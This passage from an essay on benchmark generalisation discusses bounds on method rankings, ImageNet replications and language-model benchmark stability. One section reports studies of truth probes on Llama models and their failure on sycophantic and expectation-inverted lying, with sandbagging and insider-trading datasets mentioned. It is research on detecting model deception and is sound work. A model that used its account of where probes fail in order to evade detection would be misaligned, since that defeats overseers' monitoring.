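A critic can object that the 30 tables only look like those in the collection. The three collections that Macià Antolínez built were similar in size and number of variables, yet each had a different winner. The insurer can reply by counting only problems that also match the collection in other ways, such as subject and share of missing values. This makes $D$ more believable for the remaining problems but lowers $q$. If the 50 problems are not equally important, the insurer should weight them by their value.

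Researchers often set $q$ to 1 without justification, as *STRABLE* does explicitly when it models its tables as a sample from the whole population. Anyone whose problems fall outside that population needs a lower value.

#### Arguing for L

The score's range gives a value for $L$, but usually one too large to be useful. For example, A cannot trail by more than 100 points of accuracy, but with $L=100$ and $D=3$, its lead is guaranteed to hold only if $q$ is above 97%.

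A's error rate often gives a much better limit on B's lead. If A is wrong on 4% of cases, B can lead by at most 4 points, because B cannot be right more than 100% of the time. An insurer that already uses A can measure A's error on the 20 remaining problems without running B. If that error averages below 4.5%, A keeps its lead. This argument works only where A is already accurate.

Researchers can also run both methods on a few problems drawn at random from the part that the collection misses. Suppose A trails by an average of 1 point on 16 such problems, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error is 1 point, and the one-sided 95% limit on A's deficit is about 2.75 points. This is well below 4.5 points, so the population average is at least about 0.7 points in A's favour.

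The weakest argument bases $L$ on the gaps already seen. The largest gap on the kinds of data tried limits the gap on other kinds only if those kinds are similar, which is what the critic doubts. So even if A has never trailed by more than 2 points on any kind tried, that alone does not justify a limit of 4.

### From every kind tried to a new kind

The same doubt applies to the argument that a method which has won on every kind of data set tried will also win on new kinds. Even under ideal conditions, the argument is weak when the kinds are few. Suppose that researchers draw $k$ kinds at random from all the kinds that exist, and A wins on every one. With 95% confidence, the share of kinds on which A loses is at most

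$$1-0.05^{1/k} .$$

This is 45% for five kinds and falls to 5% at 59 kinds. But researchers rarely draw kinds at random. They think of several variations on a problem, and these tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the variations nobody thought of.

The February 2026 study of truth probes, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, shows how this can go wrong. The method that a truth probe has to beat is guessing. The study built data sets for five types of truth:

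- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides
- empirical, such as that water boils at 100°C at sea level
- logical, such as that A implies C if A implies B and B implies C
- fictional, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical, about which actions are right or wrong

The ethical set contained 4,000 examples and the others about 1,200 each, half of them true. The main experiments used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes had an AUC above 0.95 on the type of truth they were trained on, and they also worked well on the other types. A probe trained on definitions, for example, reached 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also worked on most of the data sets from earlier work on honesty, which covered insider trading, role-playing and deliberate underperformance.

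The study then tested two new kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model science questions and recorded its answers. They then repeated the questions with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer. In the expectation-inverted data, the user asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the user's request and counted as the lie.

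Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUC of about 0.55 on these two kinds, barely better than guessing. Whether the result on the second kind is a failure depends partly on the definition of a lie, because some statements counted as lies were true. On that kind, a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUC of 0 and a perfect detector of broken expectations would have an AUC of 1, so a result near 0.55 means the probes did not reliably detect either. Sycophantic lying is the clearer failure, since the model contradicted its own earlier answer.

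The five types differ in subject but are less varied than they look. In four of them, the user asked the model for a fact and the model stated one, truly or falsely, so a true statement was always what the user wanted. The researchers also chose the layer and the type of probe that gave the best transfer between the truth data sets, so the successful transfer partly reflects that choice. The two new kinds of lying were a harder test because they changed the situation as well as the subject.

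A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, about as well as the best specialised probe. The model's activations therefore contain a general signal of truth, which training on one kind of data fails to isolate. This is encouraging for anyone who can collect examples of every relevant kind. But a probe's success on kinds it was trained on is not evidence that it will succeed on new ones, and the study warns that new types of deception may still escape a broadly trained detector.

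The study also found a measure that explains which probes carry over. If $u$ and $v$ are the weights of probes trained on two data sets, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, their similarity is

$$\frac{u^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}} .$$

This similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUC between pairs of data sets, compared with 56% for a version that ignores the covariance. It explains past failures well but is of little use for predicting new ones, because researchers need labelled examples of the new kind to obtain $v$, and with those they could simply test the first probe.

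*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests a way to improve transfer without such labels. In a smaller Llama model, it found that probes seem to rely heavily on surface features of their training source. A language model read examples of each main direction of variation in the activations and picked the directions that looked relevant to deception in general. Restricting the probe to these directions closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable transfer on a data set about insider trading, but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance. Human or machine judgement about which features will transfer is thus useful but unreliable.

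### Why rankings can persist when scores fall

Truth probes scored poorly on new kinds of data, but comparing methods requires only that their ranking hold. Many studies have found that rankings are much more stable than scores. This is expected because a harder data set lowers every method's score, but it can change their ranking only if it affects some methods more than others.

How often two methods keep their order on a new data set depends on the gap between them. Suppose the new data set changes that gap by an amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. Two methods that are 3.5 points apart then keep their order 96% of the time, but two that are 0.4 points apart keep it only 58% of the time. A study that compares very good methods with very poor ones will therefore find stable rankings, even if the order of the best few is close to random.

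#### New samples of an old task

The best-known replication answers Salzberg's complaint that nobody can draw a fresh sample from a fixed repository. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Existing models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but their ranking hardly changed. The table shows some of the ImageNet models.

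| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Later models lost less accuracy on the new test images than earlier models did. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test images over the years, later models should have lost more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected.

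How people select images can matter even more. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet by searching a large web collection for matching captions. ImageNet's creators had instead filtered images by looking at them, which favoured stereotypical pictures of each class. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the rebuilt version, but Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models' ranking was again stable.

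Recent benchmarks of language models show a similar pattern, with exceptions. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), rankings of 25 entries on public and held-out tasks had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.87, so about 6.5% of the pairs switched order. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing the questions changed the models' accuracy but largely preserved their order. Rankings were less stable in *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel language models' ideas are. It compared the rankings produced by different wordings of the prompt, using 30 ordered pairs of wordings. Only two pairs reached the preset rank correlation of 0.9, and in seven pairs chance could explain the similarity.

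#### New tasks

Replications with new samples show that a ranking on ImageNet holds for similar images, but not whether it holds for satellite images or images of skin lesions.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a data set as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping the same size. It has 1,000 classes unrelated to ImageNet's, with about 1,000 images each. A program chose the images from the web by their captions, without any human labelling. The researchers trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch. To avoid steering the models towards their known ranking on ImageNet, they gave each the same tuning budget and widened the search only if a model failed to train. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in exactly the same order.

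This is strong evidence that the major advances of the ImageNet era did not depend on ImageNet's particular classes or clean labels. It is weaker evidence about comparisons between methods with similar accuracy, because the nine architectures were milestones from different years, with an average gap of 3.5 points between neighbours on ImageNet. The evidence is also limited because ImageNot kept ImageNet's size, its 1,000 classes and its reliance on pictures from the web.

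Two studies that changed these conditions found much less agreement. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) trained 500 randomly generated networks that needed similar amounts of computation on ImageNet and eight other data sets. Networks that did well on ImageNet tended to do well at telling 291 species of beetle apart, but badly at spotting power lines and at recognising types of landscape, where the correlation with ImageNet was strongly negative.

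The number of classes was part of the reason. When Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet down to two classes, the results were practically unrelated to those on the full version. The average correlation was 2.5 times as high when they compared each data set with a version of ImageNet that had a similar number of classes. ImageNot had the same number of classes as ImageNet, so it could not have revealed this effect. The 500 networks were also closer in quality than nine milestones spread over a decade, which makes their ranking more likely to change.

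Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested 19 models on six data sets collected for practical purposes. Each model had already been trained on ImageNet, and they tuned it extensively on each new task. The table covers the models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet and gives every score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for 10 more points on ImageNet |
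|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The correlations are low partly because the table leaves out the weakest models, which narrows the range of ImageNet scores. The slope of the fitted line is better evidence, because narrowing the range does not by itself flatten it. On four of the six tasks, ten more points on ImageNet came with a gain of half a point or less.

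The line for satellite images may be flat because most models were already right about 99% of the time, leaving little room for improvement. That cannot explain the result for eye disease, where varying the training images more raised the score by about 3 points, while switching to a newer architecture barely helped.

Earlier work found that models with better ImageNet scores also did consistently better on 12 other data sets. Fang and colleagues found that all 12, like ImageNet, consisted of images gathered from the web, often by keyword search. The evidence that rankings carry over to other data sets therefore also came from an unrepresentative collection. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores reliably predict how models will rank on a broad class of image problems, but not how accurate they will be. Their conclusion is well supported for photographs from the web but not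 for medical and scientific images.

*SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 models that turn text into numbers on an artificial library catalogue and on two natural collections of texts. An earlier, smaller comparison had already shown that the artificial and natural rankings agreed on one form of the task, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.78. Before running three other forms, the researchers set 0.6 as the minimum correlation that would count as agreement. All four forms met this threshold on both natural collections. Every form involved assigning subjects to texts, so this is good evidence that rankings carry over to new sources of text, but not that they carry over to new tasks.

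*RehearsalBench* (2026) compared a benchmark with the real use it represents, forecasting what happens when a company changes something. Across 12 language models, the benchmark ranking correlated at 0.92 with the ranking on real changes and put 89% of model pairs in the same order. The 95% interval for the correlation was wide, from 0.50 to 0.92, because there were few models and some had very similar scores. The same five models led both rankings, but the model ranked second on the benchmark was fifth on real changes.

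Agreement is lower when the tasks vary more. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) used scores on other benchmarks to predict which of two recent AI systems would do better on a given benchmark. The predictions were right for 83% of the pairs, far better than guessing, but wrong for about one pair in six.

Some of these reversals reflect how well each model is prepared for a task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) examined two collections of mathematics problems on which language models ranked differently. After every model was briefly trained on the task, the two rankings agreed much better. Whether a ranking carries over can therefore depend on whether it compares models as they come or after training on the task. Someone who will use a model as it comes should look at the ranking before training, and someone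 who will train it on their own task should look at the one afterwards.

#### What a replication adds to the bound

New samples and new tasks support a claim about the average in different ways. Suppose again that A leads by 3 points on kinds of problem that make up 60% of the population. A fresh sample of the same kinds makes the 3-point lead more certain, but A still leads across the whole population only if it trails by less than 4.5 points on the other 40%.

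Now suppose that researchers instead test a new kind, which makes up 20% of the population, and A leads on it by 1 point. The tested kinds then contribute 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2 points to the average, so A could trail by almost 10 points on the remaining 20% and keep its overall lead. Even if A trailed by 4 points on the new kind, the tested kinds would contribute 1 point, and A could trail by almost 5 points on the rest and still lead overall.
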